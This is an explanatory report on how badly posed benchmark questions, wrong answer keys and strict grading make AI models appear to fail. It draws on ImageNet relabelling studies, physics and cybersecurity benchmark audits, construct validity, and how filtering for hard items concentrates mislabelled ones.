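# When an apparent AI failure is really a badly posed evaluation question

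## What makes an evaluation question badly posed?

Researchers test AI systems by counting how often their replies to a set of questions match an answer key, which lists the accepted replies. The questions, answer key and scoring rules make up a benchmark. A question is badly posed when it does not determine one correct answer, or when the answer in the key does not follow from what the question asked. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has been the usual test of image recognition since 2012. One of its photographs shows a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a mobile phone on it, but the key lists only "computer mouse". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's test photographs by hand and gave this one eight labels: mouse, keyboard, space bar, phone, desk, hooded sweatshirt, T-shirt and window shade. All eight are among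 the 1,000 categories from which a system must choose.

A system that answers "keyboard" has named something in plain view and still gets no credit. The usual measure on ImageNet is top-1 accuracy, the share of items on which the system's single highest-ranked answer matches the key. For N photographs, with a_i the top answer to photograph i and k_i its label:

top-1 accuracy = (number of photographs with a_i = k_i) / N

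The formula gives no partial credit, so "keyboard" and "zebra" both score zero for the desk. Both become recorded failures, meaning cases that a test scores as wrong, whatever the cause. Multi-label evaluation replaces the single label k_i with a set of correct labels and gives credit for any member of the set. This fixes the desk item, but it is also more lenient, because a system that recognized only the T-shirt would pass too.

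### From an ability to a score

A test score is several steps removed from the ability the tester wants to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, which the benchmark's makers then make a claim about. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the reply exactly matches the answer key.

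The desk photograph passes through the same steps. The ability is recognising everyday objects. The task turns this into a forced choice, in which the respondent must pick from a fixed list even if none or several of the options fit. The problem starts with the question, which is this particular photograph, because eight options fit it. Only one of them is in the answer key, and Volkov and colleagues point out that on ImageNet this choice usually reflects the search query that fetched the picture from the web. The system answers "keyboard", which also fits, and the scoring works as designed when it records a failure because the two labels differ.

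Checking questions one at a time won't reveal a mismatch between the ability a test is meant to measure and the tasks it sets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even if every question is sound and every answer in the key is correct, a high score would still be poor evidence about arithmetic with larger numbers.

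The software that runs the model can also spoil the result before there is an answer to score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and treated each score as the output of five stages: dataset, prompt, running the model, extracting and scoring the answer, and averaging. One benchmark's settings stopped the model's text at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a line break in that reasoning stopped it, so it returned nothing. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before looking for the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points, with no change to the questions or answer key.

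Finally, the fault can lie in the scoring. About 81% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review use exact matching for at least part of their scoring. Exact matching is easy to run and repeat, but it can reject a correct answer that is written differently from the one in the key.

### Model error, benchmark error and grader error

Finding the causes of recorded failures requires reviewing them one at a time. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists do this for six physics benchmarks. Their three categories matter most for the rest of this report.

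A model error is a recorded failure in which the question and answer key are sound and the model's answer is wrong. For example, one clear question in the physicists' audit asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, which are whole numbers attached to diagrams in particle physics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found all three factors correctly (48, 16 and 128) in each of four attempts, but each time it reported the sum of their reciprocals instead.

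A grader error is a recorded failure in which the scoring rejected a correct answer to a sound question. The same model was asked for the tension in a rope around three balls and answered P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The answer key had √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key's expression, but the benchmark's scoring program compares the form of expressions, so it gave the answer zero.

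A benchmark error is a recorded failure caused by a wrong answer key or by an ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete question. One example is "keyboard" for the desk photograph.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same division and adds that grading faults take more work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' replies as well as the question and its answer key. But Qwen3.6's empty replies fit none of the three types well, since the questions were sound and no answer ever reached the grader.

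Ansari and colleagues apply the label "benchmark error" whenever the question or answer key is defective, whatever the model replied. "Zebra" for the desk photograph would therefore be a benchmark error too, though it is wrong on any reading. A count of benchmark errors is a count of questions that can't be used as evidence that a model failed, and models may still have answered some of them wrongly. Classifying the errors also takes judgement. In the physics audit, two reviewers looked at 196 of the rejected answers and disagreed about the label for 56 of them, which then went to a third reviewer.

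### Five ways to pose a question badly

The desk photograph has several right answers, but a photograph of a single object can too. For example, a photograph of a woollen cardigan has two correct ImageNet labels, because "cardigan" and "wool" are both categories.

Some questions don't give enough information to answer them. A multiple-choice item in PRISM-Physics, one of the audited benchmarks, asks how long an electron took to travel from emission to detection and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds. It gives no distance, speed or timing data, yet the answer key lists 33. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information does not determine the answer. The reviewer agreed, but the reply had been scored as a failure. The multiple-choice format makes this problem worse because the correct reply is not among the options.

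A third fault is an incorrect answer key for a sound question. For a problem about two spacecraft, the answer key for the benchmark PHYBench gives a formula for a minimum speed that always simplifies to zero. In another case from the same audit, the question-writer got the algebra right but made an arithmetic error in the last line. Anyone who simplifies the spacecraft formula can see that something is wrong, but finding the arithmetic error requires reworking the problem.

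A missing assumption is harder to judge, because every question leaves something out. One challenge in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, asks for the lowest energy of a standard model of interacting spins without giving the energy formula. Physicists use two conventions for such formulas, and the spin quantities in one are half the size of those in the other. The energy multiplies two of these quantities together, so the answers differ by a factor of four. Ansari and colleagues count an omission as a benchmark error only if the answer depends on it and the reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the question. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) similarly classify a gap that sufficient expertise can fill as a minor issue and one that makes the task unsolvable as a major issue. Their example of a major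 issue is a programming task with the instruction "sort the records", whose test accepts only descending order by a field that the instruction never names and that even an expert could not infer.

Finally, a question can contain conflicting instructions. Berriche and colleagues found questions whose prompt steers models towards selecting one option when the answer key requires several, so a model that follows the prompt cannot match the key. Eight of the ten models they tested sometimes replied with a single letter, at rates of up to 33%.

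These kinds overlap. A missing assumption usually produces several right answers, one for each way of filling the gap, and adding an instruction such as "name the object nearest the centre" might fix the desk photograph question. We distinguish the kinds because they need different repairs. The desk question needs a longer list of accepted labels, the spin problem needs an extra line, and the electron question has to be removed unless someone can supply the missing data.

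### Construct validity

A benchmark could have none of these faults and still fail to measure what it is named for. Psychologists met this problem first. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Scores on a test meant to predict success in a job can be compared with success in the job, but there is no comparable outcome for a test of anxiety or intelligence. These tests need what the committee called construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it is said to measure. A construct is an attribute that the tester supposes people have and that shows itself only indirectly, in how they behave. Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the idea at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

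Their method was to ask what else should be true if the test measures the construct, and then to check. Suppose that scores on a test correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better interpretation. These findings support one particular inference from the scores, and the same test can still be worthless as evidence for another.

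Cronbach and Meehl also saw that a disappointing result does not show where the fault lies, because "any link in the chain may be wrong". The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be false, or the study may have been poor. In one of their examples, many students misread the questions on a mathematics test, which changes what a low score means. But they require anyone who rescores or reinterprets a test after a bad result to support the new reading with fresh data. Anyone who blames the question after a model has failed it needs to support that explanation in the same way.

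*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019; published 2021) brought these ideas into machine learning. It argues that computer scientists tend to treat what they want to measure and what they compute as the same thing. In one of its examples, American hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, and used software that predicted the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of white patients with the same needs, and they made up only 18% of the patients one such system selected. Software that predicted costs perfectly could still have produced this result. Jacobs and Wallach also insist that validity is always a matter of degree. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity.

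### Scored wrong, answered wrong, represented wrong

People who report that a model failed often conflate three claims: that the scoring marked the output wrong, that the output was wrong, and that the model represented its input incorrectly. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Someone makes the third claim when they see a model answer "iPod" for an apple with that word stuck on it and conclude that the model mistook the apple for a music player.

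The last step depends on the difference between representation and readout. A representation is what the model encodes internally about its input, and the readout is the procedure that turns this into one answer. A toy classifier that answers either "mouse" or "keyboard" illustrates the difference. Its representation consists of two numbers: m, the evidence that the photograph contains a mouse, and k, the evidence that it contains a keyboard. The readout computes m − k + b, where b is a fixed offset left over from training, and answers "mouse" if the result is above zero and "keyboard" otherwise. In each case below, the answer key is "mouse".

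| Photograph | m | k | b | Answer | Scored wrong? | Output wrong? | Representation wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and keyboard | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | keyboard | yes | no | no |
| Mouse only | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1 | keyboard | yes | yes | no |
| Mouse only | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | keyboard | yes | yes | yes |

The score sheet is the same in all three rows. In the middle row the classifier has detected the mouse clearly, but the offset outweighs that evidence (0.90 − 0.10 − 1 = −0.20). If a photograph of a keyboard alone gives the reverse, m = 0.10 and k = 0.90, then any offset between −0.8 and 0.8 sorts the two kinds of photograph perfectly. With b = −1 the classifier answers "keyboard" every time and gets half of a balanced test wrong. Changing the offset fixes this. No offset can fix a classifier in which m and k are equal for every photograph, because the difference between them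 then carries no information about which object is shown.

The middle row is still a model error, although the diagnosis changes. The question was sound, the answer was wrong, and the classifier would have misled a person relying on it.

A real network that answers wrongly may still contain the information needed to answer correctly, or it may lack some of it. Image classifiers often rely on a misleading cue, such as the colour of a digit when colour and digit usually go together in training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) shows that such networks often still contain the relevant features. On coloured digits, these features could be decoded almost perfectly even from networks that had scored 0% on the worst-affected group of images. But retraining the last layer is not sufficient in the hardest cases. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of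 Neural Networks* (2023) reports an experiment in which the misleading cue matched the right answer perfectly during training. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, well short of the 87.75% baseline, which suggests that some of the information never reached that layer.

Researchers look for such hidden information in language models using a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal activity. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes cases where a probe recovers the correct label although the model's scores for the candidate answers favour a wrong one. Much of this may have the same cause as the toy's error, a misplaced offset. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that most of the gap between probes and stated answers is already visible in the model's output scores and comes mainly from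 a misplaced threshold, so moving the threshold removes it without looking inside the model.

A successful probe does not prove that a model knows the right answer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered correct results from models that had given wrong ones, but noted that the probe might have picked up the two numbers in the question and learned to calculate the answer itself. Even if the right answer is inside the model, the model may not use it.

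## How often is the label at fault when an ImageNet classifier is marked wrong?

For current image classifiers, the label is at fault in somewhere between a fifth and more than half of the answers marked wrong on ImageNet. The share tends to be highest for the classifiers with the best scores. These estimates come from several groups of researchers who have relabelled ImageNet photographs since 2020. They also found that classifiers get credit for wrong answers when the label is wrong in the same way.

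### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's photographs were collected and labelled. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and typed each category's name and synonyms into several image search engines. To get more pictures, they added the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and searched in other languages. Each photograph was labelled with the category whose search had found it. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then saw a category's description with a grid of candidate photographs and selected every one that contained such an object. The makers kept a photograph if enough workers selected it, and never asked anyone to say what it showed.

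The workers were told to ignore other objects in the picture and were not shown the other 999 categories, so they could have approved the desk photograph from the previous section as a mouse, a keyboard or a desk. Sometimes two searches returned the same picture. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found exact copies of 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs among its training photographs, each with a different label from the original. Of the 331 copies they could check against a fuller list of correct labels, 66% had a label that was correct too.

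Workers who check one label at a time may also confuse similar categories. A worker who sees only the word "quill" may well accept a feather boa. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph where this happened, and another of a school bus labelled "passenger car". Some categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook". Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original check with several candidate labels for each photograph. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers approved another label at least as often as the official one. Other workers, who saw the candidates side by side and had to choose among them, picked far fewer labels.

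Animals are even harder to label, because ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier and the workers weren't trained to tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues ran a reverse image search on a photo of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" and traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost the same to a non-expert.

### Relabelling from 2020 to 2022

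Three groups relabelled ImageNet photographs in 2020. Few people can keep ImageNet's 1,000 categories in mind, so all three groups showed people labels suggested by existing classifiers and asked which were right.

Beyer and colleagues chose six of 19 classifiers, whose suggestions together covered 97.1% of the labels that five experts had approved for 256 sample photographs. Where all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without checking. For each of the remaining 24,889 photographs, five crowd workers answered yes, no or maybe to up to eight candidate labels. A statistical model then combined their answers, allowing for each worker's error rate. The resulting label set, ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The other 3,163 photographs ended up with no label and were excluded.

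ReaL allows an image to have more than one correct label. Beyer and colleagues scored ImageNet's original labels against ReaL as if they were a classifier's answers, and they got 90.02%. Two real classifiers, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%. Among the best classifiers, gains on the original labels had also begun to correspond to smaller gains on ReaL. Each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

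In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had three team members, rather than crowd workers, review every distinct answer that 72 classifiers gave to 40,683 photographs, about half of them from ImageNet. The reviewers spent three months on this and found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs. Accepting any correct label raised the classifiers' accuracy by a median of 8.9 percentage points and barely changed their ranking.

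They then trained as labellers, with two more colleagues, and took the test on 2,000 photographs. The best of the five scored 97.3% on the ImageNet half, against 95.5% for the best classifier. On inanimate objects, the best human score was above 99% and the best classifier's was 95%. All 72 classifiers got the same 27 photographs wrong, and 19 of these showed objects such as a cup or a nail. All five people got the same ten wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Only two photographs were in both groups, so at least one trained person correctly labelled 25 of the 27 that every classifier got wrong. A badly posed question is therefore a poor explanation for most of these errors.

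Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each category, and asked workers to label every distinct object and name the main one. Of these, 2,156 contained objects from at least two categories. Classifiers were about ten percentage points less accurate on these photographs, but the gap almost disappeared when the team counted the label of any object in the picture as correct. In 650 of the 2,156, most workers chose a main object other than the one ImageNet had labeled.

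By 2022 the best classifiers made so few mistakes on the corrected labels that people could review every mistake. Vasudevan and colleagues ran the classifier ViT-3B on the 20,000 ImageNet photographs that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. It scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them. In the case that gave the paper its title, the label was "dough", the classifier answered "bagel", and the picture showed an unbaked bagel. In another case, the panel accepted "taxi" for a yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what that city's taxis look like.

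The panel threw out 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, or 44%, because the classifier's answer was right, the picture was unclear or the original label was faulty. It rated 155 of the remaining 378 as major, meaning that anyone who understands the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one case, the classifier called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Major mistakes made up about 40% of the 378 and 23% of the original 676. Another 33% of the 676 were real but subtler errors, such as confusing two similar breeds of dog.

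The 44% calls for some care because the reviewers could see which answer was the classifier's and looked only at answers already marked wrong. They would never have seen a case where the classifier gave the same wrong answer as the key, so this kind of review can only raise a score. Still, the proportion was similar for a second classifier, Greedy Soups. The panel reviewed 198 of its answers that nobody had judged before and decided that 46% were not mistakes.

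Vasudevan and colleagues also made a small test, ImageNet-Major, of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong classifiers had made major mistakes. They argue that a good classifier should get nearly all of these right. The best classifier not used to choose the photographs got 42 right.

### The 2026 reannotation

Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, their relabelling of all 50,000 test photographs, in 2026. They trained seven annotators, who worked through the categories in 97 groups of related categories. Before labelling a category, the annotators looked through its photographs and wrote a definition to fit them, since the category names are often misleading. For example, the "tiger cat" photographs included tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotators drew a box around each object and flagged special cases such as toys, reflections and objects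 identifiable only from visible text.

| What the new labels show | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One label, same as the original | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One label, different from the original | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several labels, not including the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet category in the picture | 1,886 | 3.8% |

In the test, 33.3% of the photographs have several correct labels, and about 12% of the original labels are wrong. The 12% appears to include the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any ImageNet category, since the three rows without a correct original label add up to 6,036 photographs. Only 57.4% of the photographs have a single correct label that matches the original one.

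ReaL's multi-label rate was 14.9%, less than half the rate Volkov and colleagues found. They attribute the difference to their instructions, which at first told annotators to label every visible object. They dropped this rule after finding that the labels depended on how hard each person looked. In a picture of a fountain, for example, someone who zoomed in could find a T-shirt and a sock. The final rule covers only objects that stand out at first sight, but their rate is still high.

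ReaL's design probably lowered its rate too. About half of its photographs kept their original label without anyone checking for a second one, and a label could be included only if a classifier had suggested it. The share of ImageNet photographs with several right answers also depends partly on what each group considers worth naming. Volkov and colleagues automatically add "mushroom" to every agaric, which is a kind of mushroom, while Tsipras and colleagues told workers to choose one label per object and arrived at 21.6%.

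To score a classifier on the new labels, Volkov and colleagues use this formula:

Acc = (1 / |I \ N|) × Σ α_i, summed over every photograph i that is in I but not in N

α_i = 1 if p_i ∈ L_i*, and 0 otherwise

L_i* = L_i ∪ { b : {a, b} ∈ E for some a ∈ L_i }

Here I is the set of photographs, and N is the set of those with no valid category, which the formula leaves out. For photograph i, p_i is the classifier's answer and L_i is the set of correct labels. E is a list of pairs of categories that mean the same thing, and L_i* is L_i plus any category that E pairs with a label in L_i. If a photograph's labels are "laptop" and "desk", the classifier also gets credit for "notebook", which E pairs with "laptop", but not for "mouse". For the whole test, the sum covers 48,114 photographs.

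### Who gains from better labels

Correcting the labels raises some systems' scores much more than others'. In the table, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which take in pictures and reply in text. SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures with captions. EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 are classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. All figures are percentages from Volkov and colleagues.

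| Model | Original labels | New labels | One label, original correct | One label, original wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 80.92 | 46.11 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | 78.88 | 45.71 |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.74 | 88.99 | 94.23 | 42.60 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82 | 90.52 | 96.00 | 36.30 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 96.91 | 35.58 |

GPT-5.4 gains about 2,450 photographs on balance, and EVA-02 gains about 24. The order of the models reverses where the original label was wrong, with GPT-5.4 ahead. But bad labels can't explain why GPT-5.4 misses 19% of the photographs in the fourth column, where the old and new labels agree on a single answer, while EVA-02 misses only 3%.

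The scoring might explain some of it. GPT-5.4 described each picture in its own words, and software then picked the ImageNet category with the most similar name. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter, using an earlier version of the new labels that covered 625 categories and left out most of the difficult wildlife. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 77.6% when it answered freely and 82.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 category names and software converted any unlisted answer to the nearest listed name.

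Earlier studies had marked answers outside the list of categories as wrong. For one open model, LLaVA-OneVision, converting those answers to categories on the list raised accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%, so many of the apparent mistakes were grading errors. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, overstate accuracy. They usually offer one correct category and three wrong ones, and the score depends on how plausible the wrong ones are. When Kisel and colleagues replaced randomly chosen wrong options with categories that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the correct one, accuracy fell by 10–15%.

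On the 625 categories, the new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. Kisel and colleagues conclude that bad labels and bad test procedures caused much of the apparent weakness of multimodal models at classification. But part of the narrowing comes from their decision to count any answer as correct when a photograph has no valid category, which most helps the models that had failed to match the old label. Volkov and colleagues drop these photographs and find that EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7.

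The annotators may also have picked up labels from the models. Kisel and colleagues took photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels and showed them to annotators again, with the competing labels but without saying where each came from. In roughly half of the cases, the annotators switched to GPT-4o's label or added it to their own. They were not simply copying, since they didn't know which label was GPT-4o's and rejected it about half the time. Volkov and colleagues now routinely give annotators suggestions from multimodal models, and they acknowledge that these can influence annotators. A benchmark whose labels come partly from GPT-4o may slightly favor GPT-4o's successors.

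### Credit for wrong answers

The new labels change whether more than a tenth of EVA-02's answers are marked right or wrong, even though its overall score barely moves. Kisel and colleagues report how often each model was right under the old labels, under the new ones and under both. The last two columns of this table follow from those figures by subtraction and division.

| Model | Right, old labels | Right, new labels | Right under both | Share of failures overturned | Share of successes overturned |
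|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.11% | 47.94% | 35.78% | 19% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74% | 76.68% | 65.87% | 35% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.40% | 82.36% | 72.79% | 41% | 4.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 84.14% | 87.12% | 79.61% | 47% | 5.4% |
| EVA-02 | 90.13% | 90.04% | 84.37% | 57% | 6.4% |

The old labels marked EVA-02 wrong on 9.87% of the photographs. On 5.67% of the photographs (90.04 − 84.37), it was wrong under the old labels but right under the new ones, so the new labels overturn 57% of its recorded failures. Some of the overturned failures are photographs with no valid category, where no answer could have been right. If we exclude as many of those as the figures allow, EVA-02's answer was still correct in at least 27% of its recorded failures. Labels account for a larger share of failures in models that score higher, presumably because a strong model makes fewer mistakes of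 its own while the number of bad questions stays the same.

The last column shows the credit models received for wrong answers. Of the 2,972 photographs that show an ImageNet category but had the wrong label, EVA-02 matched the old label and not the new ones on about 1,800, or about 61%. GPT-4o did so on about 38%. Some repetition is expected, because the wrong label often names a category easily mistaken for the right one, and in a few cases the new label may be the mistaken one. Neither reason explains why EVA-02 repeated the old errors so much more often than GPT-4o.

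The most likely explanation is that EVA-02 learned them. ImageNet's training and test photographs came from the same searches and yes-or-no checks. A classifier trained on ImageNet learns what a quill looks like, but also which pictures a search for "quill" tends to return.

Beyer and colleagues measured this habit by comparing real classifiers with an ideal one that sees every object in a picture and names one of the correct labels at random. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so the ideal classifier would match the original label only 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and even the much weaker VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time. Both networks could therefore partly predict which of several correct labels ImageNet had assigned.

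Tsipras and colleagues looked at 650 photographs whose official label was not what most workers saw as the main object. Classifiers still picked the official label far more often than chance, which suggests they were not simply naming the main object. One example is "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet that tends to appear on someone in military uniform. Most people would say that the picture shows a uniform. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" but helmets seldom appear in pictures labelled "military uniform", so "pickelhaube" is the safer answer.

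The same habits can also cause mistakes. ViT-3B labeled an image of a plate rack as a dishwasher, which Vasudevan and colleagues' panel rated a major mistake. Eight of the ten training photographs most similar to that image showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. Poor training labels may explain the mistake, but it is still a model error.

### The drop on ImageNetV2

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs made by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. It inherited ImageNet's categories and many of its labelling problems. Classifiers scored 11–14% lower on it than on the original test, and many researchers took this as a sign that classifiers do poorly on even slightly unfamiliar pictures.

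In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue that the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 comes largely from the scoring. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's photographs have several correct labels, against about 16% of ImageNet's, so a classifier on ImageNetV2 has more chances to give a correct answer that is marked wrong. Across the 315 classifiers they tested, accuracy dropped by 6% to 14% when only one label per photograph was accepted. When they accepted any correct label, the drop shrank to between 0% and 11%, and for 78 classifiers it was below 1%.

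This comparison is flawed because the labels for the two sets came from different projects. The ImageNet set uses the ReaL labels, which list fewer correct answers than later relabellings do. Scoring the old photographs against a short list and the new ones against a long list makes the gap look smaller than it is. Shankar and colleagues had the same people label both sets. Their estimates, cited by Anzaku and colleagues, come from samples of 1,000 photographs from each set, in which 30.0% of the ImageNet photographs and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 ones had several labels. That difference is too small to explain much of the drop.

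Shankar and colleagues also accepted any correct label, and their classifiers still lost 5% to 8% on ImageNetV2. Their five human labellers' scores differed by less than one point between the two sets. This is better evidence, because the labelling was consistent and the new photographs were not much harder for people. Single-label scoring probably accounts for part of the drop, perhaps about half, and the rest looks like a real weakness of the classifiers. Even Anzaku and colleagues still found some difference when they compared photographs with the same number of labels.

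### Is it too lenient to accept any correct label?

Multi-label scoring counts even "T-shirt" as correct for the desk photograph. Volkov and colleagues accept that this is permissive and that the new scores therefore cannot be compared directly with the single-label scores of the past decade.

The results suggest that accepting any of several correct labels doesn't inflate the overall scores much. On the 31,448 photographs with only one correct label, GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% and EVA-02 scores 91.5%, each within a quarter of a point of the model's score on the whole test. EVA-02 does only slightly better, at 92.3%, on photographs with six or more correct labels. But these tend to be crowded scenes full of small objects, so their difficulty may be hiding some of the benefit of having more correct labels.

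For a stricter test, Volkov and colleagues cropped the photographs so that each picture had exactly one labelled object for a classifier to name. They expanded the box around each object as far as possible without touching any other box, and left out objects whose boxes already overlapped. This gave 38,628 pictures, which on average covered 82% of the original photograph.

Accuracy fell for every model tested this way, by 13.6 points to 77.8% for EVA-02, by 10.1 points to 78.9% for the largest SigLIP 2, and by 9.6 points to 65.8% for Google's multimodal model Gemma 4. Leniency can't explain the whole fall, because many of the cut-out pictures centre on a minor object and leave out some of the surrounding scene. But EVA-02's lead over SigLIP 2 disappeared, so at least part of its advantage on whole photographs came from something other than recognising single objects.

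The team didn't have the computing resources to run GPT-5.4 on the cut-out pictures, but they did include it in a smaller test of 323 photographs. Each photograph has several correct labels but only one kind of object that immediately catches the eye, and only that object's name counted as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 79.6% and EVA-02 scored 74.3%.

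## Why do the hardest tests collect the most bad questions?

As models improve on a fixed test, bad questions make up a growing share of their remaining failures. Researchers who build a harder test from those failures carry the bad questions into it.

### When the test stays the same

Suppose that a fraction d of a test's questions have a fault that makes the scoring reject correct answers, and that a model answers a fraction e of the other questions wrongly. As a share of all questions, d are then recorded failures caused by the fault and e(1 − d) are model errors:

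share of recorded failures that come from bad questions = d / (d + e(1 − d))

With d = 5%, the formula gives:

| Model's error rate on sound questions (e) | Recorded score | Share of failures from bad questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 84% |

No model can score above 95% on this test. Between the first row and the last, the share of failures due to bad questions rises from about one in seven to five in six, even though the test stays the same.

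Five percent is a realistic figure. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

The formula assumes that every bad question produces a recorded failure. But a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, as EVA-02 did for about 61% of the wrong ImageNet labels. At that rate, the 84% in the last row would fall to 67%. The formula also counts answers to bad questions that are wrong on any reading, like "zebra" for the desk. If the model errs as often on bad questions as on sound ones, correct answers marked wrong make up about 10% of the failures in the first row instead of 15%, while the last row hardly changes.

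Vendrow and colleagues checked 15 older benchmarks on which models had nearly stopped improving. On most of them, faulty questions caused more than half of the models' failures, but the other failures were real. For example, one question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which turned out badly because "it got full of ink", and asked what "it" was. Most of the models that Vendrow's team tested in January 2025 said the pen rather than the coffee. Researchers who retire such a test because they assume the remaining failures are noise will miss errors like this one.

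Faulty tests account for a smaller share of recorded failures when models still make many mistakes of their own. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that only 15.3% of the recorded failures it audited had been wrongly marked as failures.

### When the test is made of failures

Once models do well on a test, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the items that existing models get wrong. They hope to keep difficult items, such as a photo of an object from an odd angle. But models also repeatedly fail items with wrong labels, and the failures alone don't show whether an item is difficult or mislabeled.

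Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens by running screens on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs. ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, shows which of the original labels are wrong, so Guo could count the mislabelled photographs that got through each screen. Four quantities describe the result:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of all photographs that are mislabelled, c is the share of mislabelled photographs that survive the screen, f is the share of all photographs that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that are mislabelled. Out of N photographs, fN survive and πcN of those are mislabelled, so θ = πc/f. A screen therefore raises the share of wrong labels whenever c is larger than f.

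Guo's strictest screen kept only the 1,892 photographs (3.8%) that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels got wrong. Of these photographs, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs after Guo set aside those with an uncertain annotation.

Rearranging the equation gives c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111, so about 21% of mislabelled photographs survived. For correctly labelled photographs, the survival rate was (1 − θ)f/(1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889, or about 1.7%. Mislabelled photographs were therefore roughly twelve times as likely to survive. By the older ReaL labels, more of the original labels are wrong, 15.7% overall and 69% among the survivors, but the ratio is still about twelve.

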